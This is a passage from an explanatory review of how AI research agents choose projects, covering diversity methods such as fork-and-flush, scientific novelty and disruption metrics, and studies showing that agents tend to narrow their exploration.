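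Averroes Labs also wrote a letter recommending the method to agents that search the web for research advice, and tested about 50 versions on roughly 5,300 agents. The title mattered most. One change raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that used the method from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. But many agents that searched for general advice on choosing a research direction skipped the letter and read classic advice for human scientists. OpenAI agents doing a literature review never opened it in 221 trials. A laboratory with its own agents can avoid this problem by putting the method in their instructions.

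### Giving agents different roles

A laboratory can also make some agents bolder than others. Asaria and colleagues say their system, Research City, has about ten thousand agents. A few hundred of them act as lead researchers and compete for computing time. "Mavericks" propose uncertain projects, "followers" extend directions that already show results, and "skeptics" test other agents' claims. The designers can change the proportions and set how far each lead researcher may depart from its laboratory's mandate. The agents present results to each other only at intervals, so different approaches have time to develop first.

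These settings have barely been tested. Asaria and colleagues describe the proportions as first guesses, and they have not compared the system with an unorganised group of agents on the same computing budget. When the human in charge asked for better ways to train language models, without naming a technique, the laboratories converged on building a large model out of a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing, but others that tested the claim disagreed. The laboratories may have recognised a promising idea, or they may have crowded together in the way the roles were meant to prevent. Three AI judges reviewed each proposal, and the judge for boldness gave marks about 12 points lower, out of 100, than the other two, either because bold proposals are scarce or because that judge is too harsh.

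### Experiments on varied approaches

Better-controlled experiments have varied how agents approach a single task rather than which project they choose. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) examined about 11,000 runs by agents built on six language models. The agents worked on 75 machine-learning competitions and earned a medal if they would have placed high enough against the human entrants. The study used entropy to measure the variety in the types of model each agent proposed in its first ideas, up to five per run. Entropy is 0 if every idea uses the same type, 1 if the ideas split evenly between two types, and 2 if they split evenly among four.

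Agents with more varied ideas won more medals. But the better language models also had more varied ideas, so stronger models could just do better at both. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with only one language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions. They encouraged the standard agents to vary their ideas and told the others to propose similar ones. The share of tasks with at most two model types among the first five ideas was 40% for the standard agents and 70% for the others. The others' medal rate was 6.9 percentage points lower with one search method and 8.4 lower with the other.

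This is good evidence that the instructions made a difference, but variety may not explain the whole effect. The standard instructions also asked for a simple first idea and more advanced ones later. Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed that request from the low-variety version, so its ideas may have been less ambitious as well as more alike. The experiment also only reduced variety from the usual level, and increasing it might not help.

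In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) studied much longer runs. They ran the same agent eight times on one programming task, and the runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. The lower-scoring runs did not catch up even after much more computing. The researchers also mapped the submissions, using an AI model to judge which were similar, and found that each run mostly stayed with variations on its early ideas.

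Their remedy alternates between spreading out and concentrating:

1. Four agents start from nothing, each with about 6% of the total budget, and the one with the best score becomes the leader.
2. The leader works alone until a third of the budget is gone.
3. Four new agents then each receive a copy of the leader's files but not its conversation history. Each again gets about 6% of the budget, and the best one becomes the new leader.
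4. The system repeats this after two thirds of the budget, and the last leader uses what remains.

The fork copies the files to several agents, and the flush clears the history. The history contains the reasoning that led the agent to its current approach, so an agent without it is freer to choose another. About 54% of the budget goes to agents whose work the system discards.

Across 13 research and engineering tasks, with each task's scores scaled from 0 to 1, the method averaged 0.78. With the same total budget, a single long run averaged 0.47 and the best of four separate runs averaged 0.54, so spreading out at the start without ever returning to the best result helped only a little. Cai and colleagues also tested the method's parts separately on 11 of the tasks. A single run scored 0.45, flushing alone 0.55, forking alone 0.57 and the combination 0.71. Most of the benefit came from spreading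 out again after finding something good, which fits Zollman's argument for temporary diversity.

The common scale makes some of the gains look bigger than they are. On a circuit-like layout task called relay-lay, the average rose only from 72.59 to 72.81, while on another task, order-add, it doubled from 24.6 to 49.5. Fork-and-flush did worse than single runs on one task, an attack on a cryptographic system, averaging 144.6 against 155.3. Each of the 13 tasks also had an automatic score that could be used to decide which agent to keep, and choosing among four unfinished biology projects without one would be much harder.

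### When the extra projects are poor

Variety has no value of its own, and an agent that leaves a good project for a bad one may waste its time. Suppose that losing one of ten copies lowers the chance of solving the first problem from 0.50 to 0.49. If both solutions are worth the same, the copy that leaves needs at least a 2% chance of solving the new problem to keep the group's chance of at least one success at 0.50. At 0.1%, the move makes the group worse off unless the new solution is worth far more. The new project also has to be able to succeed when the first one fails, or it can't raise the chance of at least one success.

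Fork-and-flush relies on runs turning out differently, which happens most on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Cai and colleagues tested this with three smaller models on logic puzzles of increasing size. Repeated runs differed most when the model achieved about half as much as a strong conventional solver. They differed little on easy puzzles, where every run succeeded, or on very hard ones, where every run failed. Likewise, spreading agents across several projects won't help if all of the projects are hopeless.

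A laboratory can try to remove hopeless projects before it spreads its agents out, and in Fantl's method an agent is supposed to draw only from projects it considers worthwhile. But copies of one model may make the same mistakes about what is worthwhile, and a draw can't select a good project that every copy left off the list. Fantl says that people spread out far more than agents do, so a laboratory could ask several of its researchers to add projects before the agents draw.

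## Whether novelty can be measured and whether it pays

A laboratory that wants bolder or more varied projects could score each proposal by how far it departs from earlier work and favour the high scores. Researchers usually compute such scores, called novelty metrics, from citations or text. The scores are worth using only if they detect real departures and if work that departs further tends to be more valuable. Nearly all the evidence on both points comes from published papers, and most of it measures value by citations.

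### Unusual pairs of journals

One way to measure departure is to look at which journals a paper cites together. A paper that cites a soil science journal alongside a tax law journal probably combines ideas that few others have combined. Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, turned this intuition into a number:

1. Take every pair of journals in a paper's reference list.
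2. Count how often all the papers published that year cite the two journals together.
3. Shuffle the citations at random, without changing how many each paper gives and receives, and count again. Repeating this shows how often the pair would occur by chance.
4. Subtract the average shuffled count from the real count, and divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. The result is a z-score. A negative z-score means that the pair is rarer than chance.

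Suppose 30 papers cite two journals together, and the shuffled counts average 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The z-score is then −4, so the pair is unusual. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

A paper with many references has many z-scores, so Uzzi et al. summarized them with two numbers. The median shows how conventional the paper is overall, and the 10th percentile shows whether it contains some unusual pairs. Most papers are very conventional. In the 1990s, only 2.67% had a median below zero.

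The full study covers 17.9 million papers. For those published between 1990 and 2000, Uzzi et al. calculated how many became "hits", meaning they were in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication.

| | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional half of papers | 9.11% became hits | 5.82% |
| Less conventional half | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers were mostly conventional but included a few unusual pairs. Papers with unusual pairs but no conventional base became hits only slightly more often than the 5% average. The chance of a hit was highest for papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality, whether or not they had unusual pairs. If departure from earlier work is a sign of value, these results suggest that a small departure is better than a large one.

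Conventional papers may also have more potential readers to cite them. Uzzi et al. found the same pattern when they analyzed 243 fields separately, so field size can't explain all of it. But within a field, popular topics still have a bigger audience than obscure ones.

### First-time pairs and slow recognition

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, use a stricter test. They count a pair of journals only if no paper since 1980 had cited the two together, and give more weight to pairs that are hard to connect. They leave out the less-cited half of journals and require at least one other paper to reuse the pair within three years.

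Two journals are easy to connect if papers tend to cite them with the same other journals. Suppose there are three other journals. Papers have cited journal A with them 3, 0 and 5 times, and journal B with them 6, 2 and 3 times. The cosine similarity of these two lists, which is 1 for identical proportions and 0 for no overlap, is

(3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3) / (√34 × √49) = 0.81.

The new pair A–B therefore adds 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 to the paper's novelty score, which is the sum over all its new pairs. A pair with no overlap would add 1.

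Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who built a microscope that images a block of tissue, shaves off a thin slice and images the next layer. The microscope helped revive hopes of mapping the brain's connections. The paper cites 19 journals, which make 171 pairs, nine of them new. Its score of 5.79 puts it in the most novel 1% of its field. However, all nine new pairs include the journal *Nature Materials*, so the paper would have scored zero without that journal in its reference list.

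Wang and colleagues scored 661,643 papers from 2001 and followed their citations for 15 years. About 89% of the papers had no new pairs. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it had at least one new pair but a lower score. They then compared papers in the same field, adjusting for the number of authors and references and for international collaboration.

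Highly novel papers received 16% more citations on average than papers with no new pairs, and their citation counts varied more. Their odds of being in the most-cited 1% were 57% higher, and their odds of being in the least-cited 10%, rather than the middle 80%, were 15% higher. These differences suggest greater uncertainty, but they are modest. If 1% of papers with no new pairs reach the most-cited 1%, about 1.6% of highly novel papers do.

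The advantage took years to appear. The table gives the odds that a paper with new pairs is in the most-cited 1%, relative to papers with none.

| Years of citations counted | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | No clear difference | 10% lower |
| 4 | 15% higher | 7% lower |
| 9 | 40% higher | 7% higher |
| 15 | 57% higher | 13% higher |

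Denk and Horstmann's paper did not reach the most-cited 1% in biology until 2012. Much of the delay arises because the extra citations come from other fields, where researchers take longer to notice a paper. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited in other fields, but no clear advantage in their own, even after 15 years. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors (a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited) than comparable papers. Rewarding an agent for citations received within two years would therefore teach it to avoid highly novel work.

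A new pair counts as novel only if someone reuses it, so the definition of novelty includes a little success. Wang and colleagues report that their results held when they dropped this requirement.

### The disruption index

A paper's references show what it drew on, but not whether it replaced anything. The disruption index, also known as the CD index, uses later citations to measure replacement. It sorts later papers into three groups:

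- F papers cite the original paper but none of its references.
- B papers cite the original paper and at least one of its references.
- R papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R). It ranges from −1, when every later paper cites the original together with its sources, to 1, when every later paper cites the original but none of its sources. If 10 F papers, 4 B papers and 6 R papers appear in the five years after publication, the index is (10 − 4)/20 = 0.3, which counts as mildly disruptive.

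*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) gives examples of both kinds of score. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because later researchers had little use for the models it replaced. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the structure of electrons scores −0.22, because it built on theorems that people kept citing. A 1970 paper by Baltimore on RNA viruses scores −0.55. All three papers reported work that won a Nobel Prize, so a low score doesn't mean that a discovery was minor.

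A single famous reference can also change the score. If the paper in the example had cited one more source, which 80 other later papers also cite, R would rise from 6 to 86 and the index would fall from 0.3 to 0.06, even though the research would be the same. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) argues that the index mainly shows whether a paper has displaced its own most-cited reference. Researchers have proposed several variants to fix such problems, but *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) ran two tests on several well-known ones and found that none passed both.

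### Whether science has become less disruptive

Park and colleagues calculated the index for 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010 and for 3.9 million patents. The average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant, so the averages fell because the number of other papers grew. Many readers took the study as evidence that science had become too cautious.

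Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to missing data. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, no later paper can belong to the B or R groups. The paper in the earlier example would then have 14 F papers and no others, and its score would rise from 0.3 to 1. Older records lack references more often, which makes older science look more disruptive.

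A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 from the original charts, although they still counted toward the averages. In a similar database, Holst and colleagues found that 97% of such papers had no recorded references. They checked 100 of these papers at random, and 93 had references in the published version. When they removed the papers with no recorded references, the decline for papers disappeared and the decline for patents shrank. Shuffling the citations produced nearly the same decline as the real data, because shuffling doesn't change papers with no recorded references.

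Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains when they use the critics' own statistical model. They also said the critics' data contain three times as many works without references as their own data, and that nearly 100 studies have found a decline, some without using citations. *Nature* published both sides on August 12, 2026. According to INSEAD, the business school where he works, Park described the remaining decline as equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, in *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation*, maintains that almost all of the decline disappears.

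The critics are surely right that the early averages are too high, since an average of 0.52 would make the typical social science paper of 1945 nearly as disruptive as Watson and Crick's. But the title of their published comment, quoted in Park, Leahey and Funk's *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption* (2026), is a weaker claim than the one in the 2024 version. The wording of papers also provides some support for a decline. Park and colleagues found that titles had become less varied, and that verbs such as "produce" and "determine" had given way to "improve" and "enhance". The loss of variety is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of distinct words tends to fall as the number of titles grows. Some decline seems likely, but its size is still in dispute.

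Whether disruptiveness has declined matters less for choosing projects than the publicity suggests, because even a steep decline would not show that a disruptive project is a better bet than one that builds on earlier work.

### Measuring novelty from text

References are an indirect guide to what a paper contains. *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text* (Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, 2023) points out that authors often cite work that had little or no influence on them. Text-based metrics use the paper's own words instead. Kadriu (2025) describes a set of these metrics that counts new words, new phrases and new combinations of either in titles and abstracts, and measures how much a paper's meaning differs from that of earlier papers.

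To measure distance in meaning, a language model usually turns each text into a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) measures how crowded the area around an idea is and compares it with the areas around its neighbours. Given one novel and one ordinary idea, it ranks the novel one higher 82% of the time in computer science and 76.5% of the time in biomedicine. But no expert labelled the ideas in those tests, so the results don't show whether the method agrees with specialists.

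Few studies have compared novelty scores with expert judgments. When Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues published *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019), they knew of no earlier attempt to check the journal-pair scores this way, although many studies had already used them. In *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026), a text-based score was higher for papers that experts had tagged as novel, and it matched the tags better than Uzzi et al.'s score did.

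In the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, the largest comparison so far, more than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 recent papers, and 30 teams tried to predict the ratings (Anajama, 2026, *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*). The winning system, from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, uses a language model to read each paper's full text and references. One of the organisers said software could detect the experts' consensus more reliably than an individual person could.

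Agreement with experts is also an imperfect test of a novelty measure, because people who like a paper may also rate it as novel. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) took 200 papers with very high or very low scores for technical novelty from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers once scored novelty separately. One AI system, which was supposed to compare each paper with related work, matched the reviewers' ratings well, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement). When Liu and Zhai gave it summaries of work related to a different paper, the correlation hardly changed, at 0.68. The correlation vanished among accepted papers alone, so the system's ratings apparently reflected how good the abstracts were.

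Liu and Zhai therefore tested ten systems without human ratings. They changed the set of earlier papers and checked whether the novelty score moved in the right direction. For example, adding an exact copy of a paper to that set should lower the paper's score. Two metrics based on distance in meaning passed this test at least 99% of the time. When Liu and Zhai instead reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and scattered them across several earlier papers, one metric passed 66% of the time and the other, the crowding method, passed 53% of the time.

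The same two metrics did badly on 197 real cases in which a reviewer had named an earlier work that undercut a paper's novelty. The better-known one, which uses only the distance to the nearest earlier paper, responded to that work in 25% of cases. OpenNovelty, a system that has a language model compare individual claims, was more promising. In two areas of research, it traced 76–78% of the scattered claims to the right papers and raised no false alarms in 99 checks.

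Departure from the literature is also easy to fake. In *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?*, Arleo describes testing an AI novelty detector he built on a fabricated paper with invented units, misapplied equations and no data. The detector scored it 0.70, or "moderately novel". After Arleo added a check for evidence and testable claims, the score fell to 0.40.

### Projects that never became papers

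Even a perfect measure of novelty in published papers would not measure the risk of novel projects, because most long shots fail and failed projects seldom lead to papers. Wang and colleagues show that highly novel papers have a wider spread of citations, but they can't count the novel projects that ended with nothing to publish.

As in the biomedical study by Foster and colleagues, the missing projects could reverse the conclusion. Suppose that only papers in the most-cited 1% have any value, and that 1% of ordinary papers and 1.6% of highly novel papers are in that group. Highly novel projects are then the better choice only if they lead to papers more than 62.5% as often as ordinary ones, and a database of published papers can't show whether they do.

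Reviewers may also have filtered out the weaker novel projects. Wang and colleagues cite research in which evaluators gave highly novel proposals lower scores. If funders hold such proposals to a higher standard, the ones they fund will be better than the average novel proposal. A laboratory that told its agents to pursue every novel idea would then do worse than the published record suggests.

A novel paper may come from a project that was never risky. A team that uses a standard instrument to measure a material nobody has tested is almost certain to get a publishable result, and the paper's references may pair journals that no one has paired before. A mathematician who attacks a famous conjecture with familiar tools will probably fail, but any resulting paper may have an entirely conventional reference list. The image-recognition network without attention between patches was also a bold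 goal, but a paper about it would mostly cite other machine learning work, so the journal-pair scores would probably rate it as ordinary.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of value, partly because they depend on how many people notice a paper. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, having twice as many references was associated with about 55% more citations, having twice as many authors with about 20% more, and being highly novel with only 16% more. Longer papers by larger teams may well be better, but it is hard to believe that doubling the references adds more than three times as much value as a new idea.

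### Using a metric before the work is done

Most of these scores are available too late to help someone choose a project. The usual version of the disruption index needs five years of later citations, and Wang and colleagues' score needs three years to see whether anyone reuses a pair. Shibayama (2026) separates such after-the-fact indicators from those available in advance, but even the score of Uzzi et al. needs a reference list. An agent can write one for a proposal, but it can also raise its score by adding a reference to an unrelated journal. *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge*, by RAND Europe, one of the competition's organisers, lists perverse incentives among the risks of using novelty indicators in research funding.

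Text-based metrics can score a proposal before any experiment. They are most useful for catching duplicates, since even those that need little compute find copies and close paraphrases very reliably. A laboratory could run one on every proposal and have a person or a claim-by-claim system check those that pass. It could also use the distances between proposals to check whether a hundred agents have crowded into the same area. For both purposes, the metric only has to measure how similar two texts are.

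The laboratory can't decide which of two unfamiliar projects to fund by novelty score alone. Weitzman's rule, for instance, requires each project's cost, its chance of success and its value if it succeeds. Two proposals can be equally far from the literature when one has a 3% chance of working and the other 60%, or when one would lead to a new drug and the other to a curiosity. If the laboratory funds the proposals with the highest novelty scores, it may also fund ones like Arleo's fabricated paper, which are unlike earlier work because they make no sense.

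## What research agents choose by default

If a laboratory neither scores its agents' proposals nor tells them how much risk to take, the agents' habits largely determine what they work on. Researchers have studied these habits by following agents through long projects and by comparing thousands of agent proposals with human papers. Most have found that agents stay close to existing work. They have found it harder to tell whether this comes from the language model or from the workflow, meaning the instructions, rules and tools around it.

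### A hundred experiments in Dublin

Safdar and Saadeldin at University College Dublin recorded the image-recognition agent's choices in detail over its ten weeks of work. About 80% of the agent's total gain on CIFAR-10 came from the feedforward layer, which was already standard in transformers, so the agent found its biggest improvement without exploring. The rest came from many small refinements.

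In the later phases, every experiment extended the current best design. The agent never returned to a design it had discarded, even when progress stalled. It tended to propose something close to its latest success and skipped several directions suggested in its instructions, such as training the network to imitate a larger one.

The pattern is clearest in the last phase, when the instructions required bold structural changes. The agent found a small improvement by adapting a published method for making attention more efficient. Its next five experiments were variations on that method, and all five failed. The agent repeatedly wrote notes such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on the next turn. A sixth experiment tried a different mechanism and also failed.

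Safdar and Saadeldin trace most of this caution to the keep-or-revert rule. Their main evidence is that when they gave the same model access to the literature, the share of experiments that changed the network's code, and not only its settings, rose from 2 in 42 to 16 in 21. The agent also planned to return to an earlier design if progress stalled, but the workflow had no step for doing so. When the researchers moved it to a harder dataset, it retried training techniques that had failed before.

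It is unclear how much of the jump in code changes came from access to the literature, because the researchers also gave the agent permission to change the code and encouraged it to try new mechanisms. The new kind of experiment raised the best accuracy from 95.1% to 96.6%, but it succeeded about as often as the old kind (38% compared with 36%). Its average gain per success was smaller, at 0.19 points compared with 0.29, even without counting the feedforward layer.

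Safdar and Saadeldin attribute two other habits to the model rather than the rule. When the agent searched the literature, it kept returning to a few well-known papers. And after a bold experiment failed, it made only small changes for several turns. The workflow allowed another bold attempt, but the agent didn't make one until a person prompted it. Some retreat is reasonable, because a failure is evidence that similar ideas will fail too. Judging whether this agent retreated too far would require comparing it with a person or a second agent working from the same results.

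All of this comes from one run of one agent on one problem, and a second run could have gone differently because a language model's proposals vary by chance. The researchers divided the blame between the workflow and the model by judgment, and they offer that division as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Narrowing to parameter sweeps

A broader test suggests that the Dublin agent was not unusual. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, whose subjects included dark matter and dead trees. Each agent had 12 hours, eight GPUs and a short instruction to improve the score. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, and the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, improved the scores by 10.4% on average.

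The gains came almost entirely from routine engineering, such as adjusting learning rates or making networks deeper. The agents often started with varied ideas, but once something worked, they spent the rest of the run on parameter sweeps, which try many settings of the same design. In a typical case, an agent found in the first hour that an activation function helped, then spent most of the remaining time tuning around it. Zhong and colleagues call this exploration collapse. The agent in the shadow evaluations also stopped exploring early, though it had no score to improve.

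The agents were also poor judges of novelty. Claude Code repeatedly described a cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough. Such schedules lower the learning rate along a smooth curve during training, and researchers have used them for years. An agent that makes this mistake could respond to an instruction to try something new by running a standard experiment.

However, sweeps were a sensible response to the task, because an agent with 12 hours and a single number to improve has little reason to gamble on a new theory. To learn what agents prefer when scoring gives them no incentive to make small changes, researchers have to look at proposals.

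### Agents' ideas and human papers

For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), Tang and Yang collected 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They combined five methods of generating ideas with five language models. The simplest method was a single prompt, and the others had agents criticise their own ideas, work in stages, hold discussions or run tournaments. Each attempt started from five related papers. All the instructions included a request for novelty, and one specified ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

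Tang and Yang compared the ideas with human papers, using a language model to measure distance in meaning.

| | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

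The human papers in the first row are the starting papers, and those in the other rows are later papers that cite at least one of them. Agents' ideas have no citations, so each idea's score is the average for the 20 human papers most similar to it.

Some of these gaps probably come from the design of the study. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to fall between them, which makes a collection of such ideas less spread out. A human paper that cites one of the five in passing may be about something else, which makes human work look more adventurous. The citation score is also a weak guide to impact. Tang and Yang tested it on human papers and found a rank correlation of only 0.155 with actual citations.

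The agents mostly took their research questions from the starting papers and proposed new methods for answering them. Only 10.5% of their ideas addressed a research question absent from those papers, while 90.4% used a method absent from them.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked at the reasons people and models give for a project. For each of 11,683 papers from leading machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, they identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired it. Each of nine models read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed its own idea. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted all the ideas, including its own, into seven kinds of motive and seven kinds of method.

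Depending on the model, 47.1–64.2% of the AI-generated ideas set out to connect separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Replacing one part of an existing method was the main operation in 9.1% of the human ideas, but in 0.9% of those from the two models that Chen and colleagues examined more closely.

The prompt may have encouraged this preference, because it asked the models to look for gaps across several papers. Chen and colleagues report that other wordings produced the same preference, but every version still gave the model a small set of papers. Connecting literatures is also not necessarily cautious, since a proposal that joined two distant fields would score as highly unusual on the journal-pair metrics. The study is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they avoid risk.

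### Predicting the papers of 2026

*IdeaTaste* measures whether agents pick the projects that a research community goes on to pursue. The researchers gathered papers from before 2026 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Agents built on six language models searched these papers and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared the proposals with 11,566 papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

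One score compares the reference lists of proposals and human papers. If a proposal cites 20 of the older papers, a human paper cites 30, and 10 of these are the same, together they cite 40 different papers, so their overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. The researchers find each proposal's highest overlap with any human paper and each human paper's highest overlap with any proposal, then combine the averages of the two sets. A group of agents therefore can't score well by matching the human papers in only one part of a field.

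The other score compares ideas. A language model breaks each abstract into its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, then judges which parts match those of similar documents. Rarer matches count for more. Among the 2026 papers on machine learning systems, 28% share a problem with a similar 2026 paper and only 4% share an approach, so a matching approach counts about two and a half times as much as a matching problem.

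Human papers seldom match one another closely, so the researchers also scored the 2026 papers against each other to set a human baseline. On average, agents reached about 26% of that baseline on citations and 18% on ideas, and no group reached half of it on either. Larger groups scored only slightly higher, even with 17 times as many proposals.

The agents' proposals were most similar to human work in their problems and motivations, and least similar in their approaches and plans. For example, models made of many "experts" run slowly when the experts they need are not in memory. In one paper, human researchers retrained the part of the network that chooses the experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An agent instead proposed leaving the network unchanged and predicting which experts it would need, to load them early. Another proposal from the same AI model matched the human approach.

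The human level is somewhat too demanding a standard for the agents, because researchers writing in 2026 could read each other's new papers and react to the same new models, while the agents had literature only up to the end of 2025. On the other hand, four of the six models may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training, but those four matched fewer human ideas than the two older models did.

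A proposal that resembles no human paper could be a good idea that people overlooked. To test this, 11 reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. Half the documents had a match in the other group. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| | Contribution | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' proposals with a match | 45.5 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
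| Agents' proposals without a match | 45.1 | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |
| Human papers with a match | 53.5 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| Human papers without a match | 54.5 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 49.0 |

The proposals without a match had the lowest expected success, and reviewers thought their contribution was no greater than that of the others. On average, then, they lacked the larger payoff that justifies a long shot's worse odds. Each group had only 48 proposals, so the 7.6-point gap in expected success could shrink in a larger sample.

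Agents' proposals as a whole also scored 20 points below human papers on expected success. The comparison is unfair to the agents, because the human papers describe finished work and people seldom publish projects that fail. Even so, the lower scores are a reason not to assume that an agent's proposal will probably work just because it stays close to the literature.

### Whether agents should resemble people

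Resemblance to human papers is a useful standard because specialists thought each published project was worth months of their time, which is a more serious commitment than rating an idea on a form. But agents that matched human choices perfectly would only duplicate work people were going to do anyway.

The *IdeaTaste* results also show that a model that matches more human ideas does not always produce better ones. Llama 4 Scout matched the largest number of human ideas of the six models but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received the highest, 46.9, close to the human average of 49.5.

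Reviewers may also favour familiar ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. They preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. This preference could partly explain the low marks for proposals without a match, although human papers without a match did not have the same disadvantage.

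A study of 41.3 million papers found that AI adoption reduces the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. If human research keeps narrowing, agents' work could come to resemble it more closely without becoming any more adventurous.

Proofs give mathematics a standard that doesn't depend on resemblance. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents that worked toward a shared goal but chose their own directions, without a coordinator. They obtained new results on five problems, including a much better lower bound for a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and wrote theorems explaining some of their constructions. People had supplied the problems, so this is better evidence of how agents choose methods than of how they choose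 questions. Mathematics was the only field in which Tang and Yang did not find agents' ideas more concentrated than human papers.

Resemblance to human papers is most useful for checking a whole group of proposals. If a thousand proposals cover only a small part of what a field goes on to study, the agents are probably missing something. But a lack of resemblance is a poor reason to reject any one proposal, and an agent rewarded for matching human papers would have no reason to attempt what people had missed.

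### A society of 936 agents

Finished studies are better evidence than proposals, because to finish one an agent has to make its idea work. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that appeared on November 19, 2026, describes the largest collection, which comes from a twelve-week project in which 936 agents shared a preprint server (Torres, 2026, in *No. 036*). People set the research topics and budgets, and the agents were supposed to do the rest.

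Maier describes a comparison of 125 agent studies with 166 human papers from leading conferences, all on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built themselves and did not propose a solution.

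The comparison favours the human papers, because conferences had already rejected the weaker ones and nobody had filtered the agents' papers in the same way. The difference was much smaller in a blinded comparison with 202 ordinary human preprints. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored 0.39 points lower on novelty and about two points higher on experimental rigour. But two AI models gave those ratings, and all 21 text-only AI judging set-ups that the same project tested failed a simple check with scrambled text.

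The agents mostly ran small diagnostic studies, yet only 22.6% of their studies reported support for the main hypothesis, a rate low enough to suit a community devoted to long shots. Manso's contract for exploration combines tolerance for failure with a large reward for eventual success. The agents' community gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, which resembles the first part, but it seems to have lacked the second. This may have made failed tests easy to publish without encouraging agents to attempt anything harder.

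### The model or the workflow

To separate the effects of the model from those of the workflow, an experiment must change one and keep the other fixed. The Dublin study can't separate them because it used one agent and changed several parts of the workflow at once. The 936-agent comparisons can't either, because human and agent papers differ in too many ways.

Zhong and colleagues provide the best evidence that the workflow matters. They gave the same agents three short documents, which they call skills. In one, they told the agent to read widely and act as a "crazy research scientist" who disdains parameter tuning. In another, they explained how to manage experiments and keep the GPUs busy. They used the third to ask the agent every hour whether it was designing creative experiments or just adjusting settings.

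With these documents, the average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex, which ran on GPT-5.4. On an electricity grid benchmark, Opus switched to training the network directly on the grid's physical laws, and its reduction in error grew from 64.4% to 91.0%.

Codex's results also became more uneven. Its best gain rose from 15.4% to 42.7%, while its worst result fell from 2.8% below the published score to 12.8% below. Bolder experiments would produce this kind of spread, but so could chance differences between runs. The three documents were provided together, and better use of the GPUs may account for part of the improvement.

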